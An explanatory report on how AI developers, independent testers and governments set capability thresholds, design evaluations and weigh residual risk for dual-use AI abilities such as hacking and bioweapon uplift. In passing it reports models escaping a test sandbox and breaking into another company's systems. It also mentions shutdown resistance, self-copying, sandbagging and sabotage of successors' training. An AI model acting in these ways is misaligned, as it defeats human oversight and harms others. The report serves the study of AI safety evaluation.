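# How evaluators decide when AI capability gains become a safety concern

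## What is being decided, and by whom?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large AI model, that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Agents are now good at searching software for security flaws. A company can use an agent to find and repair flaws in its own code before anyone exploits them, but a criminal can use the same agent on the same code to find ways to break in. A faster agent helps both of them. Abilities that serve both helpful and harmful ends are usually called dual use. AI developers, independent testers and governments all have to judge when such an improvement has made a model dangerous enough to need new precautions.

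*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples of both uses already happening. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face then used AI to investigate the break-in, and reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

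Many impressive skills raise no safety concern. According to CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a barrier that had kept a particular person or group from causing a particular harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but it does not supply the centrifuges. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so an agent can do far more of that work itself.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and residual risk

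Arguments about whether a model is dangerous often confuse four things. Capability is what a model can do at its best, given good tools, careful prompts and enough computing time. Propensity is how likely the model is to act harmfully or outside its instructions when it is able to. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or scale of harm, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits, and security against theft of the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. "Risk" here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments.

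Capability and propensity are easy to confuse because both concern the model itself. A model with no tendency to misbehave can still be dangerous because it may do what a malicious user asks, and a weak model may do little damage even if it constantly breaks its rules.

The four can change in different directions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people a month try to use a flaw-finding agent for break-ins. A filter stops half of them, and the agent succeeds for one in ten of the rest, which makes 50 break-ins. The developer then releases a new version that succeeds three times in ten, behind a filter that stops 95% of attempts. Only 50 attempts now get through, and 15 succeed. Capability has tripled, but the number of break-ins has fallen by 70%. The public product is therefore safer if the better agent attracts no extra attackers and each break-in does no more damage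 than before, though neither is safe to assume. Theft of the model, however, has become more dangerous, because the same 1,000 attempts without the filter would yield 300 break-ins, against 100 with the old model.

Propensity can also change independently. The developer might train the new version to follow its instructions more reliably, so that it strays outside them once in 1,000 jobs instead of once in 100. That is an improvement, but each lapse now comes from a model that is better at hacking.

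Something close to the filter example happened in June 2026 to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. Officials had identified weaknesses that could allow misuse, according to DW. They let a small group of American cybersecurity firms back into Mythos 5 first, so a dual-use skill went first to the people most likely to use it for defence. On June 30 the department lifted the controls altogether. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys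 Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reported that by then Anthropic had added a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks attempts to exploit flaws.

The government thus changed its verdict on the same two models after the safeguards changed. The filter was probably only part of the reason. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff had pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

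### Who tests, who advises and who can block

Most testing happens inside the companies that build the models. A developer's own safety team can examine a model while it is still in training and can run it with every safeguard removed. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to testing versions that its staff had trained for misuse, and to repeating the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Outsiders rarely get access that deep. The drawback is that the testers work for the company that wants to sell the model.

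The people who know most about a model's dangers tend to advise rather than decide. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, its Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group judged the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, then decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. Company leaders appointed the group's members and could act without consulting it. OpenAI kept the core of this arrangement when it later rewrote the framework. The group assesses residual risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether to deploy.

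Independent groups are the second kind of evaluator. The best known is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and studies how companies manage their risks. Such a group can check a developer's methods, notice what insiders have missed and publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes. It cannot stop a release, and it usually needs the developer's permission to see anything beyond the public product. Bengio and colleagues point out that outside teams often miss weaknesses when their access or resources are limited, so finding no problem is poor evidence that there is none. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that the companies produce themselves or on outside assessors whom the companies select.

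Governments have also set up evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and works with other government bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an order described in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the center had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Fortune, 2026).

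In July 2026 Transformer put the US centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, and the British institute's at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff. The safety documents that OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 model, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the US centre. Some of the US centre's findings may be unpublished, because administration officials told it in June to stop publishing its reviews. But it also had no permanent leader by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House.

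Neither institute has regulatory power, and companies take part in their tests by agreement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing models' hacking skills, completed in August 2026, is also voluntary.

That leaves two parties that have blocked models or could do so: the developer's leadership, which answers to its board, and a government using powers it holds for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. Transformer found that the US centre's test results had hardly any influence on that order, and the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with the Treasury Secretary, who has no direct role in AI testing, and the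 Commerce Secretary signed the letter.

### The chain of decision

A decision about a more capable model runs roughly in the order below, though companies divide the work differently and the steps overlap. The example is the flaw-finding agent.

1. Staff write a threat model: a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. It might describe a criminal gang that already has servers and a way to collect ransoms, but has nobody skilled enough to find new flaws in hospital software.
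2. The developer sets a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. For the gang, the level might be an agent that finds and exploits such flaws without expert help.
3. Testers run capability evaluations. They give the model good tools and plenty of time, because a determined attacker would do the same.
4. Someone turns the results into a verdict. The model has reached the threshold, or it has not, or the testers cannot rule it out.
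5. The developer puts safeguards in place and tests again to see how much risk remains.
6. Decision-makers set the residual risk against the benefits. They may also ask about marginal risk, meaning how much the agent adds to what the gang could do with other available models and tools.
7. An executive signs off on a full release, a release to vetted users only, a delay, or a halt to development.

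A "cannot rule it out" verdict can be enough to make developers act without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers reached this verdict about new models in 2025 and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The sixth step is the least methodical. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use explicit numerical limits on risk. AI developers typically do not, so two companies could agree on every test result and still reach opposite decisions. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before a release, whether a developer was right to accept the risk.

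New evidence can also overturn a verdict. OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They revise their forecasts and now expect the next model to reach the highest danger level in hacking within six months. The company then has to arrange safeguards before it finishes training that model. In such a case, a discovery at the third step means that the fourth has to be repeated.

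### Where "if-then" commitments came from

Developers link thresholds to responses through if-then commitments, in which they promise to take certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain ability. A typical commitment is that if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the company will tighten its security and monitor use in real time. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about whether AI will ever become that dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

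According to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of company policies built this way in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed on December 18 with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

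OpenAI's beta framework covered four kinds of danger: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would grade a model on each from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. A very capable model could therefore still be released if its safeguards were good enough, and these could include restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI's staff called their grades speculative and expected to revise them.

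At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of those twelve set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since rewritten their policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. It now uses the labels High and Critical for a model's capabilities, and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient in a separate report.

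## How is a feared harm turned into a capability threshold?

To write an if-then commitment, a developer has to describe the ability that will trigger it. A condition like "if the model becomes dangerous" is too vague to test. A score of 80% on a hacking exam is easy to check, but somebody would have to explain why 80% matters. Developers therefore start from a harm and reason backwards to the ability that would make it more likely.

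### From the harm to the ability

For the criminal gang, the feared harm might be an attack that shuts down hospitals across a region for weeks, so that many patients die. The developer's staff break the attack into stages. The gang must get into one hospital's network, find an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use, turn the flaw into an attack that spreads before anyone notices, and keep the systems down while engineers try to restore them.

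At each stage, the staff ask what stops the gang now. The gang can buy stolen passwords to get in, but it has nobody who can find the flaw. An AI agent that could find it would remove that obstacle, so the ability to find the flaw becomes the threshold.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause that harm. The set is minimal because an attacker can supply the rest. For example, a gang that can already collect ransoms does not need a model for that.

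The clearest result of this method is the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026). It covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's staff judged that scarce human expertise is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. They picture a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and use a weapon. A model reaches the threshold if the team could do both with the model in place of the specialist.

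That wording specifies who is attacking, what they lack, and how bad the result would be. It also depends on a judgement about which stage is hardest. If the main obstacle were hands-on laboratory skill, testers would be measuring the wrong ability. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026.

### OpenAI's five criteria and two levels

A developer also has to choose which harms deserve a threshold at all. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, a capability becomes a "tracked category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

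1. Plausible: staff can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: staff can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
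5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria, namely biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). OpenAI put several other dangers in a second group for further study. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests).

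OpenAI set the bar for severity high on purpose. It says it wants to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and other parts of the company deal with lesser harms. The second criterion is harder to defend as a measure of danger, because a risk is no smaller when nobody knows how to test for it. Yet a capability that fails this criterion gets no formal threshold. OpenAI partly addresses this by paying for research on the dangers in the second group, so that they can move to the first.

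Each tracked category has two levels. At High, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. At Critical, it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical threats, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) make a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help when connected to laboratory tools.

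The two levels also require safeguards at different times. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a High model and tighter security while developing one. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In 2025 it had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

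In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can attack many hardened real-world systems without human guidance. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. These definitions may change, as OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to revise the framework because its newest models required a broader approach.

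### Anthropic's and Google's levels

Anthropic also has a lower weapons threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. This is close to OpenAI's High level. At both companies, the lower threshold covers helping amateurs with known weapons, and the higher one covers helping experts with new weapons.

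A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for such systems in high-stakes settings applies when people rely heavily on a system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

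Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a company could cross this threshold without improving the model. A model that is below the threshold as a customer-service chatbot might cross it once engineers let it work across their research computers. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

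A fourth threshold concerns automated research. None of the four covers hacking.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also separated what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. For new weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model. It expects this to require security that can resist well-funded thieves. On its own, Anthropic plans only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances. The drawback is that crossing the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to doing, on its own,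 everything it thinks safety requires.

Google uses the name "critical capability level" for its main thresholds. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, has five. Two of them depend on uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they had without it:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale.
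- For hacking, the model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on the same scale.
- For manipulation, the model can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. Google calls this level exploratory.
- For accelerated research, the model has already helped to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically.
- For automated research, the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

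The April version also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear sooner. One covers weapons that could do significant but not severe harm, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control without further safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains assessments against both kinds of level.

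| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower level | Novice makes a known biological or chemical threat | People with basic training make or obtain and use a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Attackers with low to medium resources could do significant harm |
| Weapons, higher level | Expert develops a new threat, or the model makes one without human help | Well-funded team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | Attackers with low to medium resources could do severe harm |
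| Hacking | High and Critical levels | No threshold | One critical level |
| Misaligned models | Under study, no threshold | Ability combined with reliance and access | Stealth and situational awareness |
| Weapons uplift compared with | Tools of 2021 | AI models of 2023, for new weapons | No generative AI |

The last row matters because a fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated across models. Suppose each new model makes attackers 50% more likely to succeed than the model before it. No model looks alarming when compared only with its predecessor, but after three generations attackers succeed more than three times as often as they did at the start.

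Companies also want a warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google's staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company reset a warning after it has gone off.

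### Starting from a tolerable level of risk

All the thresholds above are limits on what a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. In principle, a developer could choose the risk threshold first and calculate the capability threshold from it. The hospital attack, with invented numbers, illustrates the calculation.

Suppose that gangs attempt 20 attacks a year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If the authorities tolerate up to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, a model crosses the capability threshold when it multiplies the chance of success by more than 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5.

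The staff make that multiplier testable by going back to the stages. Suppose a gang has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 10% chance of finding a suitable flaw, a 10% chance of making the attack spread, and a 20% chance of keeping the hospitals down for long enough. Its overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of finding a flaw from 10% to just over 25% crosses the line through that change alone. A model that only helps gangs get in can never cross it, because a 50% chance can at most double. This is why developers look for the stage where a shortage of skill holds attackers back.

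The calculation also shows that testers using that method, who watch only the hardest stage, can miss the combined effect of gains at two stages. Suppose a model raises both of the 10% figures to 16%. Neither increase alone would cross the line, but together they multiply the chance of success by 2.56, which is enough to cross it.

But every input is uncertain. The number of attempts is a guess because the authorities see only those that get far enough to be noticed. The chance of success is even harder to estimate because there are so few successful attacks to learn from. If the true chance is 0.1%, there is an 82% probability of seeing no successful attack in ten years. If it is 0.5%, which would put the expected number at twice the tolerated level, that probability is still 37%. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore be little help in determining which figure is right.

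Small errors in these estimates change the answer a lot. If the number of attempts and the chance of success are both half what the staff assumed, the expected number of attacks is 0.005 a year, and a model could raise the chance of success tenfold before that number crossed the line. If both are double, the expected number is 0.08, which is over the line even without AI.

The model may also change how many people try. If easy access to an agent raises the number of attempts from 20 to 30, the tolerable multiplier falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. Safeguards raise the tolerable multiplier. If a filter stops 12 of the original 20 gangs from using the model, but they still try without it, the model could make the other eight almost five times as likely to succeed before the total passed 0.05. The tolerated level is a political choice that experiments can't determine.

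OpenAI's documents suggest that the link between harm and capability thresholds can be loose. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. Yet the upper two of its three biological and chemical tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the amount of harm, the much lower bar for harm should have produced lower thresholds. But the same thresholds may suit both definitions, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon might cause either amount of harm, and capabilities may grow in jumps too large for the difference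 to matter.

### Counting computation instead

A third kind of threshold is based on training compute rather than on harm or ability. Training compute is the number of basic calculations that computers perform while training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

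Regulators can apply a computing threshold early, because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts. The amount is also easier to check than a claim about skill. But it measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about an eighth of that in three years, and an equally dangerous model would fall well below the threshold. Advances in reasoning can also unlock new abilities with less additional training than before, according to OpenAI's framework.

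*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about all three kinds. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University, invited 379 people in autumn 2024. The 166 who took part each rated their agreement with up to 98 statements.

The experts broadly agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes. One might be used to determine whether a model needs a closer look, and another whether it needs more safeguards or whether its developer may release it. They also agreed that training compute alone should never determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They thought outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, governments should be able to enforce them, and neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when they exceed a threshold.

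The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about how large a part compute thresholds should play. Supporters said compute is easy to measure, while critics said companies can game the number and it soon goes out of date. They also disagreed on how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all. That doubt may be more common than the survey suggests, because Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Most of the people they invited also belonged to an OECD network of policy experts.

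Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, and developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards. Deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable requires assessing the risk itself, because neither threshold measures it.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Most companies have not stated, in a form an outsider could check, how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

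The scores need careful interpretation. The SaferAI team judged companies' written policies rather than their practices, and gave more credit for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. The benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The scores also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy and Google's tracked levels, which both appeared in 2026.

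Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and their results partly support this. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 75% on governance, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but even the best existing practice in risk analysis is weak.

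Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Google also acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The hospital example partly supports both companies, because its inputs are so uncertain that a tolerance of exactly 0.05 attacks a year would look far more scientific than it was.

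A stated tolerance can be useful even if it is imprecise. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that names no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders cannot easily see what the limit is or notice when it is loosened. A company that wrote down "one attack every 20 years" and later changed it to "one every ten" would have to explain why. The strongest reason to state a number is therefore that it helps hold companies to account, even if it is a poor forecast.

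Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only "appropriate" measures, it is hard to show that it broke that promise, so the law may reward the vagueness that critics complain about.

### Whose skill does the model raise?

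The hacking thresholds in OpenAI's and Google's main frameworks don't specify who the attacker is, a gap that the weapons thresholds mostly avoid. OpenAI's High level in biology specifies a novice, and Google's weapons level specifies attackers with low to medium resources.

Counting successful attacks without weighing their damage can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 amateurs each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a damaging break-in this year, and that 50 professionals each have a one-in-five chance. The expected number of break-ins is then one by amateurs and ten by professionals. Model A makes amateurs ten times as likely to succeed and doesn't help professionals, which raises the total to 20. Model B makes professionals 50% more likely to succeed and doesn't help amateurs, which raises the total to 16. But if a professional break-in does three times as much damage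 as an amateur one, model B leads to more total damage, with 46 units against 40 for model A. A test that used only amateurs would find no added danger from model B.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, describes the High threshold for hacking as vague. It also points out that the threshold concerns automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it can replace them. OpenAI's wording leaves some room to count such help, because it lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and does not exclude others. According to the critique, the worry is smaller if a company offers a model only through its own servers, because the company can withdraw the model after small-scale misuse, which will probably come to light before anything larger. That helps less when attackers steal a model or when its developer has published it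 for anyone to download.

OpenAI has since become slightly more specific about who would receive the uplift. The second of the three hacking tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifies substantial uplift to "small organizations", in wording otherwise close to that of the High level. That description gives testers a starting point for recruiting suitable people, although a criminal gang and a small security firm may differ widely in skill.

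In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not predicting that models will stay below the thresholds. If they are right, the date a model crosses a threshold may be a poor guide to when harm will follow.

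In the hospital example, much would depend on whether hospitals repair their software within days or within a year, and on how quickly gangs learn to use the new agent. Slow change does not favour the hospitals if the gangs adapt faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The more resilient hospitals become, the more capable a model must be to pose the same danger.

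Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems already takes some of this into account, because it depends on how much people rely on a model and what they let it access. A developer can observe both within its own company, but before a release it is much less able to predict how fast thousands of hospitals will install a patch. It can still test the model, and for irreversible harms it has to act before it learns how well everyone else has adapted.

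## What test results show that a threshold has been crossed?

In September 2026 Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for skills that could help people make biological weapons. Its staff had decided in advance which scores they would consider notable, and the model beat several of them. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the notable score was 0.80. On a multiple-choice virology exam it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. On a test of designing RNA sequences, it did better than three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had taken it.

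The conclusions were less clear than the scores. In the model's system card, the safety document published with it, Anthropic said it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had reached the lower weapons threshold, which covers helping people who have basic training. The company treated the model as if it had. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers replacing a world-leading specialist.

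A threshold describes what people could do with a model in the world. Evaluators have to infer whether a model has crossed it from how the model did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, and some kinds of evidence support that inference much better than others.

### From benchmarks to observed use

The evidence that is easiest to collect comes from automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Staff can run them on every version of a model during training and compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of AI developers, explains that a developer can clear a new model by showing that it is less capable than one the developer has already judged safe. Anthropic made this argument for Claude Sonnet 5, which did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research.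 Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

Small differences between scores mean little, however. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology exam, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, although neither model had changed.

Expert probing, often called red teaming, costs more and shows what kind of help a model gives. Anthropic asks specialists to work through a catastrophic scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given any model a 4. The experts also found errors that no exam would have revealed. The model gave doses and yields that turned out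 to be guesses, and it reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors.

The drawback is that so much depends on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the system card, agrees that the model probably did not reach the higher threshold. But it points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the company's biology verdict.

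One of Anthropic's own exercises is also hard to reconcile with that verdict. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The experts still had a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. The exercise also tested only planning, since no team carried out its plan.

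An uplift trial tests more directly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. The trial is cheaper if all the work is done on a computer, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which recruited 57 biology novices for tasks from eight benchmarks. Such a trial can show whether a model helps people answer questions or write code better, but testing whether it helps them keep cells alive requires a laboratory and many weeks.

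Observed use is the most realistic evidence, but evaluators get it only after people have the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. These cases prove that people attempt misuse, but they are weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because a company counts only the misuse it detects. The cases also mostly concern older models, and only one involved the company's strongest model families, Fable and Mythos.

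### Ruling in and ruling out

A single success can be enough to show that a model has an ability. An agent that breaks into a well-defended test network without help has shown that it can, even if it failed many times before. Testers still have to check that the model didn't see the answer in training or exploit a loophole in the marking. For the RNA test, Anthropic uses unpublished sequences so that no model can have memorised them.

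Ruling out an ability is much harder than demonstrating one, because a model can fail a test for many reasons. It may lack the ability, or it may have had bad luck, poor tools or too little time. Bad luck is the easiest to account for, because testers can calculate how likely a model with a given success rate would be to do that badly by chance.

A model that fails a task 30 times out of 30 might still succeed almost one time in ten. If its true chance of success on each try is *p*, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. At 95% confidence, testers can reject only values of *p* that make this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. After 300 failures out of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. When every try fails, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of tries.

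A limit of 1% on the success rate per attempt can still leave a high overall risk, because attackers can try more than once. At a true rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers who want to be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance overall need about 58 failed tests, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker will make, or 584 for an attacker who tries ten times. Repeated attempts are a serious problem in hacking, where an agent can try again within minutes and see at once whether it got in. They matter less in biology, where one attempt may take weeks.

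The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If testers run one task 30 times with the same broken tool, they learn little more than they would from one run.

It also assumes that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would. Drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, training and computing time is called elicitation. Suppose a skilled attacker would succeed three times as often as the testers. The limit on the attacker's success rate is then about 29% after 30 failed tests and about 3% after 300. More tests lower the limit on the testers' success rate, but they can't show how much more often an attacker would succeed. If the testers always stop the model before it has time to finish, even a million failures would be no evidence of how often it would fail for an attacker who lets it run.

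The outside reviewers suspect something like this in the RNA test. Anthropic let the model process a million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The human specialists had two to three hours, and the reviewers value the specialists' time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. In a second version of the test, Anthropic gave the model twice as many tokens, much more time and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and its results improved on every measure. The earlier attempts may explain much of the improvement, but it still shows that the model could do better than it did in the first version.

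### How large should the safety margin be?

Developers need to act before a test result reaches the capability threshold. An early-warning threshold is a lower test result that triggers action, like the alert thresholds in Google's framework. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin. It has to cover how much models may improve before the next test and while staff prepare safeguards, as well as how far the test may understate their ability.

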